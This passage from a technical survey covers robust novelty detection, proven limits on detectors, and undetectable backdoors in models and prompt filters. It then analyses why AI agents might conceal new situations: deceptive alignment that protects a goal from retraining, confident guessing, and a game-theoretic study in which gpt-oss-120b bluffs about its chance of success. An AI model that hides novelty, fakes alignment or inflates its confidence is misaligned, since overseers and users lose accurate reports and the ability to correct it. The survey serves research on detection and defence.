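In the sorting robot example, S₉₅ is 0.70, and a dented bottle and the spray canister both have a median score of 0.91. The bottle's noisy copies score 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.94, so its spread is 0.01 and its final score is 0.70 + 0.21 × 6 = 1.96. The canister's copies score 0.70, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, so its spread is 0.05 and its final score is 0.70 + 0.21 × 2 = 1.12. The car battery's median of 0.51 is below S₉₅, so it keeps that score however steady its copies' scores are. Without this condition, the bonus would reward very unfamiliar inputs whose scores are low but stable.

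By the formula, the final score exceeds S₉₅ exactly when the median does, so the bonus changes no decision at a threshold of S₉₅. It only helps at stricter thresholds, and not much on average. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, with the GEN base score, it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.85. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it made practically no difference, which fits the finding that steadiness is a poor guide to familiarity on those sets.

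ROSS's main advantage is that it protects about equally against attacks in both directions. The table compares the fDBD score with and without ROSS.

| Familiar set and budget | fDBD, familiar altered | fDBD, unfamiliar altered | ROSS, familiar altered | ROSS, unfamiliar altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
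| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These are large improvements, but at the largest budget they mostly move a detector from reliably wrong to close to chance. HALO scored 0.78 and 0.80 at that budget on the same unfamiliar sets, so retraining still helps considerably.

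Adding more noise reduces the effect of an attack but also makes the detector less accurate when there is no attack. With GEN as the base score, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 when an attack of 8/255 raised the scores of unfamiliar images. At 0.1 the figures were 0.85 and 0.54. At 0.25 they were 0.59 and 0.50, so the detector was stable mainly because it was barely better than chance even without an attack. The time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics processor can score all 25 copies together.

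The attacks behind these results targeted the base score, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues report that attacks within 8/255 couldn't reliably lower ROSS's performance without access to the network. But their only attack on ROSS itself, the weak one described earlier, used just five noisy copies and a single budget, so the table's AUROCs may well be too high.

### Proving a limit on the score

A certificate proves that no damaging change exists within the budget, replacing the search for one. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network could take, rather than following a single input through it.

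For example, if the two-value detector S = 0.5 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ receives x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.70, and each can change by up to 0.03, then x₁ lies between 0.47 and 0.53 and x₂ between 0.67 and 0.73. The highest possible score is 0.5 + 3 × 0.53 − 2 × 0.67 = 0.75. The certificate correctly fails, because an attack can reach this score, which is above the threshold of 0.70. If each value can change by only 0.01, the highest possible score is 0.65, which proves that the detector will flag every allowed version of the input.

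Repeating this calculation through the layers of a deep network makes the intervals too wide. Suppose a later layer subtracts two quantities that both equal x₁. The true difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic computes the range as if one could be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. After many layers, the ceiling may be too high to prove anything.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore trains the network to make the ceiling low around unfamiliar training images. If the intervals guarantee that none of the robot's three raw class numbers can exceed another by more than 0.5, the largest class probability is at most 1 / (1 + 2e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.45. Any threshold above this maximum catches the input and every altered version within the budget. However, this training restricts the network and tends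 to make it a worse classifier.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein avoided that cost in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) by dividing the work between two networks. A small certified network estimates the probability g(x) that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities c_y(x). With K classes, the combined output is:

p_y(x) = g(x) · c_y(x) + (1 − g(x)) / K

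The detector weights the classifier's probabilities by g, a small network's score for how familiar the input is, and spreads the remaining 1 − g evenly over the classes. If interval arithmetic proves that g stays below 0.2 near some input, then with three classes the largest probability there stays below 0.2 + 0.8/3 ≈ 0.47, however confident the classifier is. The even spread never changes which class ranks first, so ordinary accuracy stays the same. The guarantee depends on the small network, which has to separate familiar from unfamiliar images while staying simple enough for interval arithmetic to give tight bounds.

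Both methods limit the acceptance of altered unfamiliar inputs, but they don't stop an adversary from causing false alarms by altering familiar ones. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), by Béthune and colleagues, presents a method that limits both errors. The network's design ensures that its score never changes by more than the input does, measured by ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values). An input that scores 0.10 below the threshold therefore stays below it under any change of length less than 0.10, and an input that scores 0.10 above the threshold likewise stays above it. The method only works with a restricted type of network.

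Noise can also provide a certificate, without any access to the inside of the network. Chiang and colleagues (2020) developed the bound for object detectors in *Detection as Regression*. Let the score be the median over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If an adversary changes the input by at most r in ℓ2 distance, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

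Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution below the point t standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, r/σ = 0.5 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so the median score under attack can't exceed the 69th percentile of the original scores.

Let q be that 69th percentile, so that 69% of the original input's noisy copies score q or less. The adversary's change moves the centre of the Gaussian noise by half a standard deviation, which can lower the probability of scoring q or less from Φ(0.5), or 69%, to no less than Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50%. At least half of the altered input's noisy copies therefore still score q or less, so their median can't be higher than q. If q is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.70, no change of that size gets the input accepted. By the same argument, the median can't fall below the 31st percentile, which protects familiar inputs from false alarms.

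A detector has to estimate these percentiles from a sample. With 25 noisy copies, it would have to use the 22nd lowest score to be 95% sure of not underestimating the 69th percentile. ROSS's decision at S₉₅ depends only on the median, so the bound would apply there too, apart from sampling error in the median. However, Stoica and colleagues don't offer a certificate.

The bound would cover only very small changes in any case. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, an ℓ2 change of 0.125 alters each by about half a brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74, nearly seven times σ = 0.25, and the bound is then so close to the top of the distribution that it rules out nothing. ROSS's ordinary AUROC had already fallen to 0.59 at that noise level. Reducing the noise to σ = 0.1 weakens the bound, because the same 0.125 change then raises it to the 89th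 percentile. Training the network on noisy images would probably reduce this trade-off, since ROSS used networks trained without them.

### When only false alarms have a limit

The detectors above stay fixed after deployment. Other detectors keep learning by storing the most unfamiliar-looking inputs in a memory bank and comparing new inputs with them. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that such a bank can ruin a detector even without an adversary. If the detector stores a familiar input by mistake, similar familiar inputs start to look unfamiliar, and the detector stores those too.

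Let ρ be the share of the bank that doesn't belong there. Across 4.3 million additions, the chance that the next addition was wrong was close to a + bρ, with a ≈ 0.05 and b ≈ 0.95. The bank settles where ρ = a + bρ, so ρ = a / (1 − b), which is close to 1. In practice, familiar inputs came to fill more than 90% of the bank. When novelty was rare and came in bursts, the AUROC fell by 0.16 on average.

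Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, decides what to store by comparing each input with a fixed reserve of familiar examples, never with the bank. The reserve also guarantees a limit on false alarms. WARDEN ranks each new input among 1,500 reserve examples by how unfamiliar it looks. A familiar input from the same source as the reserve is equally likely to take any rank, so it lands in the most unfamiliar-looking 10% at most 10% of the time. An adversary who controls only the unfamiliar inputs can't change this limit.

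Balachandran tested this with a mimicry attack that moves each unfamiliar input's internal features part of the way towards the nearest example in the reserve. WARDEN's false-alarm limit was 10%.

| Fraction of the way moved | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.615 |
| 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

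The guarantee held at every strength, but detection collapsed. By the end, a familiar input was about eleven times as likely to raise an alarm as an unfamiliar one. An operator watching only the false-alarm rate would have seen an improvement.

The attack edits internal features directly, which gives it an advantage over a real adversary, who might not find an input that produces the edited features. However, it moves every input in a straight line without searching for the best direction, so an optimized attack might need a smaller change.

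WARDEN's guarantee also doesn't cover an adversary who alters the familiar inputs, and it weakens if those inputs drift over time. In the same work, a threshold set on training data for 10% false alarms produced 19.4% on later familiar data. A separate method for resetting the threshold without labels reduced this to 4.2%, but caught only about two-thirds of what a correctly set threshold would have caught. With the same 10% allowance for false alarms, WARDEN's detection rate was about 0.11 lower with its memory bank than with the fixed score alone.

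So it is worth asking of any hardened detector which error has a limit, and for which inputs.

| Method | Error with a proven limit | Inputs the proof covers | Attacks tried | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | None | None | On its own score, by its designers and by others | Retraining; weaker ordinary detection at 8/255 |
| HALO | None | None | On its own score, by its designers | Retraining; about 11 points of accuracy |
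| SaGD | None | None | Standard attacks on class labels | Retraining |
| ROSS | None | None | Mostly on the base score; one small test on ROSS itself | Weaker ordinary detection; 25 scores per input |
| Interval bounds | Accepting unfamiliar inputs | Altered unfamiliar inputs within ε, where the ceiling is below the threshold | None needed within ε | Restricted network, or a small extra one |
| Median smoothing | Both errors | Inputs altered by at most r, where the percentile clears the threshold | None needed within r | Weaker ordinary detection; many noisy copies |
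| WARDEN | False alarms, on average | Unaltered familiar inputs from the reserve's source | Mimicry in feature space, not optimized | Lower detection rate |

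## What no detector can guarantee

A certificate proves that one particular detector withstands attacks within a given budget. Researchers have also proved limits that apply to every detector, or to every detector that runs in a reasonable time. Each limit depends on assumptions, and a detector can sometimes overcome the limit if it has information or computing power that the proof doesn't account for.

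### Noticing an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing an altered image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, although many researchers had assumed it was much easier. He considered a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust around a familiar input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within the budget ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn a classifier that meets this condition into one that never rejects and is robust at half the budget, ε/2.

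The new classifier runs the original classifier on a possibly altered input x̂. If the original returns a label, the new classifier returns the same one. If the original rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the original accepts, and returns that input's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the original accepts x. Call whatever it finds x′. The distances add up to at most ε:

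d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within ε of x, the original either rejects or gives the correct label. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is correct.

For example, suppose a bottle has the value 0.50 and ε is 0.10. An attacker moves the bottle to 0.55, and the original classifier rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0.50 to 0.60 and finds that the original accepts 0.58 as a bottle. The original could not have classified 0.58 as a can, because 0.58 is within 0.10 of the real bottle.

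By what coding theorists call a ball-packing argument, a code that can detect up to ten errors in a message can also correct up to five. Any two valid messages in such a code differ in at least eleven places, so balls of radius five around them don't overlap, and a receiver can correct the errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has another input within ε/2 of it that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result under a wrong label. Everything within ε/2 of the altered input must then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen. The same rule makes the detector reject unaltered inputs around which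 the classifier isn't robust.

Both constructions require a search that is impractical for a neural network, so their main use is to check published claims. Suppose a detector gets 90% of CIFAR-10 images right at a budget of 8/255, where rejecting an attack counts as a success for the detector. By the theorem, a slow classifier could get 90% right at 4/255 without rejecting anything. The best classifier known at the time got about 79% at that budget, so Tramèr argues that the detector's designers are implicitly claiming a breakthrough.

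Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether slow classifiers are easier to make robust than fast ones. But the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction uses no extra data.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. For example, the reported results for the Mahalanobis-distance detector implied 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the designers had tried only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. Results from adaptive tests can also fail the check. One team reported good results on handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that budget an attacker can replace one digit with another,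 so the team's attack must have been weak.

Ignoring computing time, letting a system abstain therefore at most doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand. Even that gain depends on the operator accepting false alarms on altered inputs. If rejecting a slightly altered stop sign counts as a failure, the system has to label every altered version correctly, so being able to abstain doesn't help.

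Tramèr's theorem covers only altered versions of familiar inputs, which have a correct label. A mailbox has no correct label for a traffic-sign classifier, so the only right response is to reject it, and the proof, which relies on recovering the correct label, doesn't apply. A classifier could be robust around every real sign and still label a mailbox, and all inputs close to it, as a stop sign. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that catches altered novel inputs, or provide a way to build one.

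### What familiar data can't reveal

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm can learn to recognize novelty from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any rule available to it could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. Leaving aside mistakes in classifying familiar inputs, the error is:

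(1 − α) · false-alarm rate + α · miss rate

Here α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The training data contains no information about it.

Suppose a robot has handled parcels weighing 10 to 20 kg, and new kinds of parcel weigh 18 to 28 kg, with all weights equally likely within each range. The overlap between 18 and 20 kg contains 20% of the familiar parcels and 20% of the new ones. Let α be the fraction of incoming parcels that are new kinds. If the robot accepts parcels in the overlap, its error rate is 0.2α. If it flags them, its error rate is 0.2(1 − α). When α is 0.1, accepting gives an error rate of 2% and flagging gives 18%. When α is 0.9, accepting gives 18% and flagging gives 2%. The training data looks the same in both cases, so the robot must use the same policy for both, and that policy will be far from the best in at least one of them. More examples don't help, because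 the robot would face the same choice even if it knew both weight ranges exactly.

Fang and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the sources may overlap, α could have any value, and the detector is free to accept everything or flag everything. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that knowing α in advance can remove the obstacle. But even when the problem is learnable, the best detector can make errors. If the robot knows that α is 0.5, its best policy has an error of 10%.

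*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for the AUROC, even though the AUROC doesn't depend on α. In the parcel example, suppose a second kind of new parcel weighs 2 to 12 kg. The best score against heavy novelties ranks the heaviest familiar parcels as least familiar and has an AUROC of 0.98. The best score against light novelties does the same with the lightest parcels. A score that treats both ends alike gets 0.96 against each kind, while a score tuned to one kind can fall to 0.94 against the other. The robot can't tell from its training data which kind it will meet.

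Removing the overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. For ordinary neural networks, Fang and colleagues (2022) showed that detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10-sized images, and a detector that can assume only the lack of overlap can safely accept only images it has already seen. Garov and Chaudhuri proved a stronger version, in which detection stays unlearnable however flexible the detector is, even if the amount of data it needs is allowed to vary from case to case.

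A gap between the sources makes detection learnable. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also found that non-overlapping sources are learnable if the probability density of either one varies smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties. This is less certain for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the training data. Fang and colleagues left their learnability as an open question.

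The gap τ also determines how large an attack such a detector can withstand. An adversary with budget ε can move an unfamiliar input to within about τ − ε of the familiar ones, or move a familiar input ε away from them. A distance threshold can separate the two only if ε is less than τ − ε, so the gap must be more than twice the budget. The detector also needs a training example close to nearly every familiar input, which would take an unrealistic amount of data for images compared pixel by pixel. Designers therefore usually measure distance in a network's internal representation, where familiar inputs cluster more tightly. However, a tiny change to the pixels can move an input a long way in that representation.

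### What cryptography can hide

The limits on learnability hold no matter how much computing power a detector has. Other limits apply only to detectors that must finish in a reasonable time, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in that time.

Several of these results concern backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that someone plants in a model so that certain inputs, called triggers, make it behave differently. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results. First, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a user who can only submit inputs can't find even one on which it differs from the original. Second, if certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard, a trainer can backdoor two simple types of network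 with one hidden layer so that even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell the backdoored network from an honest one.

A buyer therefore can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model from an untrusted trainer. The second result also limits certificates. In the backdoored network, a small change to any input can flip the output, so a valid certificate has to fail. If the same certificate succeeded on honest networks of that type, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for any efficient method. So it must fail on the honest networks too. Certified detectors avoid this problem by using networks built or trained to make proofs possible.

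*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks with three restrictions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Honest and backdoored networks of this kind are statistically almost identical, so nobody could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

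Their backdoor lets a trainer make a secret change to any input while barely changing the network's output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot this way changed the network's output less than swapping in a picture of another boot did. A novelty detector that reads only this output has the same problem as with the steel cylinder that looked like a bottle, but one that reads the raw input could still detect the difference. Networks without the backdoor also have such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the secret.

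In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives, which is closer to what a novelty detector does. In their game, an attacker picks an honest function, and a trigger is drawn at random. The attacker then builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest function on all but a small share s of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

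If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d · s, up to a maximum of 50%, which is no better than guessing. With d = 1,000 and s = one in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. With s = one in a thousand, the product is 1 and the attacker may reduce the defender to guessing. The VC dimension also governs how much data is needed to learn such a function, so in this sense defence is as hard as learning. The defender trains new functions on samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a vote among them on the input in question, which resembles the detectors that stop when trained models disagree.

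The result is worse for a defender with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that someone can obfuscate programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart two with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, if the model can be any circuit of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with a full description of the circuit. So no practical detector can protect every model of a type broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

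*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts before a language model sees them. It proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. An external filter that is much faster than the model therefore can't be guaranteed to work for every model.

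A second theorem shows that a filter on a model's outputs can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only where judging whether an output is harmful is extremely hard. Many harmful outputs are easier to judge than that.

### Whether training produces such cases

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that ordinary training leads to them. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI safe, but their proof doesn't go that far, since a filter may still work well on the models people actually build. They admit that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but note that a seemingly contrived weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain let attackers steal over $60 million in 2016.

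Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the looser sense that its workings are hard to read. Their game also differs from training because an attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. If a model learns by itself to behave differently in some situations, its training and architecture determine which ones.

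Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that one common method of installing a backdoor can't hide it cryptographically. In this method, the attacker's secret rule for recognizing triggers affects training only through the labels on the training examples, so a training procedure that installs the rule has in effect learned it from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. An attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from the labels.

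Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. When recovering the secret required solving a standard hard problem from cryptography, both stayed at chance level.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and having the model's weights doesn't supply them. The proof also assumes that the triggers come from the same source in training and in use, so it doesn't cover what an agent does in situations unlike any in its training. It excludes backdoors that an attacker plants through the randomness used in training or writes directly into the weights, which are the methods used in the earlier impossibility results. Cryptographic concealment is thus a realistic concern when someone else trained the model, but much less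 so when developers control their own training code and randomness.

### What inside access and computing power add

Access to a model's internals can make detection far easier. Christiano and colleagues proved this for decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf that holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore reaches a depth of 20 or more at most 1,000 / 2^20 of the time, or about 0.1%.

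Suppose a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in the honest tree and another in the backdoored tree. Every input that reaches both leaves also gets a changed answer, so at most one input in 2^40 can reach both, and the two leaves' depths must add up to at least 40. The honest leaf is almost always less than 20 steps deep, so the backdoored leaf must be more than 20 steps deep. The defender can flag any input that goes that deep, without collecting examples or running the tree on other inputs.

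Neural networks have no such simple measure, and the result on circuits shows that a full description of a model isn't always enough to detect a trigger. Records of how the model was made may help more. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily recognize the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers with the whole training process and dataset may likewise be able to detect a trigger in a model whose workings are obscure.

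More computing power helps a filter against time-lock puzzles, because if it can run for as long as the model does, it can solve the puzzle itself. But running such a filter takes a lot of computation, and Ball and colleagues point out that its operators then have to make sure the filter is aligned too. If the model shares a secret with the person writing the prompts, no efficient filter works, even one with more computing power than the model, assuming one-way functions exist.

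An operator can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that adds random noise to the input before classifying it, much as smoothing does for novelty scores. The method works if the operator knows how large a change the backdoor needs. A malicious trainer who knows how much noise to expect can build a backdoor that uses a larger change, and the noise needed to stop it may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs. Buyers can instead require the trainer to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm with honest randomness. The proof requirement adds considerable computation, and it is much harder to arrange when the buyer also relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

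## Why an agent might hide that a situation is new

An agent can recognize that a situation is new and still have a reason to carry on without reporting it. Suppose carrying on is worth D more to the agent than handing over. With probability q someone discovers its silence, and discovery leaves the agent K worse off than handing over would have. Silence then pays on average if:

(1 − q) · D > q · K

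With D = 10 and K = 30, the two sides are equal at q = 0.25, so the agent does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. If K is only 2, it does better by staying silent whenever that chance is below 83%.

The agent doesn't have to work this out. If its training rewarded carrying on more than stopping, it will tend to behave as though D were positive.

A separate detector raises q even if the agent never consults it, as long as someone investigates the alarms. Raising K can backfire if the agent is penalized for admitting that a situation is new rather than for staying silent about it. A later section discusses this risk for penalties on a model's written reasoning. D can come from how developers grade the agent, from a reward for being used, or from misaligned goals.

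### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average. Since a wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance, K is zero and guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models keep confidently stating falsehoods, because developers optimize models to do well on such tests.

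Benchmarks commonly give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent examples, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software. Training on human ratings also discourages expressing uncertainty, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because extra honesty tests would matter little beside the benchmarks that determine a model's ranking. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. A developer who trained for the new scoring would still look worse on any leaderboard that kept the old scoring.

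Models rarely say when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was still a poor guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.56.

The same experiments included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or event they referred to. To answer, a model has to assume the missing detail, much as an agent in an unfamiliar situation may assume that familiar conditions hold. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context first, and 52% of the answers to these questions were wrong. Grading may not be the only reason caveats were so rare, since a model that can't detect when it is guessing won't hedge either.

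### Goals that an honest report would endanger

An agent with misaligned goals could have a much stronger reason to stay silent about a new situation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a possibility called deceptive alignment, in which an agent has a goal that differs from the one its training rewards. The agent behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal.

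In one toy example, a robot runs five times on a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its goal to A. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then switches gets to B three times. A robot that knows these rules serves its original goal better by cooperating until training ends.

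Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. The agent's goal must extend beyond the next training update, or it would have no reason to protect its future self. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually.

An agent that meets these conditions has to look for novelty itself to know when training is over. It could notice real camera images instead of simulated ones, a longer run than usual, or more stored memories. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could remove every such difference, because people want agents largely to solve problems that weren't in training.

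The agent also gains by not reporting what it notices. An alarm would bring in an operator who might stop or retrain the agent, so the threat of modification would return just as it seemed to have gone. A deceptively aligned agent might notice differences that its developers' detector misses, unlike the CoinRun agent, which apparently didn't notice the change at all. The agent would also place a high value on continuing and expect little punishment for doing so, which would make D large and K small.

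Whether training produces such agents is much less certain. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether their conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and they don't know when training would favour a goal that extends across updates. They think this is most plausible when the task itself requires planning across episodes. A real agent would also have to infer the rules that the robot in the toy example knows from the start, and working out that training will end may take fairly advanced reasoning.

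An agent that looks for chances to defect also has less computation left for its task than one that has the intended goal, so any pressure for speed favors the second agent. And training might correct an unintended goal before the agent understands enough to protect it.

In reply, Hubinger and colleagues argue that the extra effort may be small compared with what a complex task already requires. They also point out that many wrong goals fit the training data as well as the right one does. Once an agent with a wrong goal starts to cooperate, training has little left to correct, so the goal tends to persist. They call this analysis speculative.

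The argument is therefore good evidence about what such an agent would do, but weak evidence about how common such agents will be. An agent can also pass over signs of novelty without having a hidden goal, as Claude models did in incidents the next section describes.

### Reward for being used

An agent that earns a fee for each task has a reason to look capable. Training on human feedback can create a similar motive without anyone intending it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, modelled the resulting conflict as a two-round game between a user and an agent. Each round has four steps:

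1. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success on the task is high or low.
2. It reports "high" or "low" to the user.
3. The user either does the task herself, which costs her effort e and always succeeds, or pays the agent a fee c to do it. A completed task is worth r to her.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise she learns nothing about how it would have done.

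The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most. Agents also differ in ability, which is the share of tasks that are easy for them. The user can't observe honesty or ability directly, so she revises her beliefs about both as the game goes on.

If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating is worth rp − c to the user and doing the task herself is worth r − e. She therefore delegates when:

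p > 1 − (e − c)/r

With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 60% of tasks are easy for it. If strategic agents always report "high", the user gets that report on every easy task and on every hard task that a strategic agent receives. If she thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest, the chance of success after a high report is:

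(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

This is above 0.7, so she delegates even though she knows some agents lie. If she thinks the agent is only 10% likely to be honest, the figure falls to 0.675 and she does the work herself. An honest agent then loses the work too, because its high report looks the same as a liar's. She stops delegating when she puts the chance that the agent is honest below 25%.

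Honest reporting by all agents is not an equilibrium in this game, because a strategic agent with a hard task would gain by lying. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute any failure after a "high" report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 10% of the time. The strategic agent could then report "high", collect the fee and keep its reputation.

How much a strategic agent inflates its reports depends on how much a failure would harm it. For simplicity, suppose the user already knows the agent's ability, so a failure changes only her confidence that it is honest. If she starts at 70%, a failure after a high report lowers her confidence to 29%. That is still above 25%, so a strategic agent can safely report "high" on every task.

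If she starts at 50%, a failure lowers her belief to 15% and the agent loses the next job. Bluffing on a hard task then earns one fee now and keeps a 30% chance of the next, for an average of 1.3 fees. An honest low report earns nothing now but secures the next fee. An agent that values both fees equally will therefore always bluff. In the silence inequality, K is zero because an agent that bluffs and fails ends up with one fee, the same as if it had been honest.

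Constant bluffing stops being profitable only if the agent values the present fee at less than 70% of the next one. In that case, it bluffs on about 43% of hard tasks. If it bluffed more often, it would lose the user's trust when it failed, but if it never bluffed, failures would carry no penalty and it could start bluffing without risk. The agent in this example therefore lies more to a user who trusts it more.

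An agent that expects to fail can also persuade the user not to delegate the task, so she never sees it fail. Arghal and colleagues proved that strategic agents understate their chances of success on easy tasks only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so it didn't need to estimate its own ability. They also told it that it was strategic and should maximize its payoff. On the tasks where its chance of success was 15%, it reported high confidence 56% of the time.

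The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When constant bluffing was the best strategy, it bluffed 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The rate also depended on the prompt, with the original version giving 56% and four others giving between 62% and 86%.

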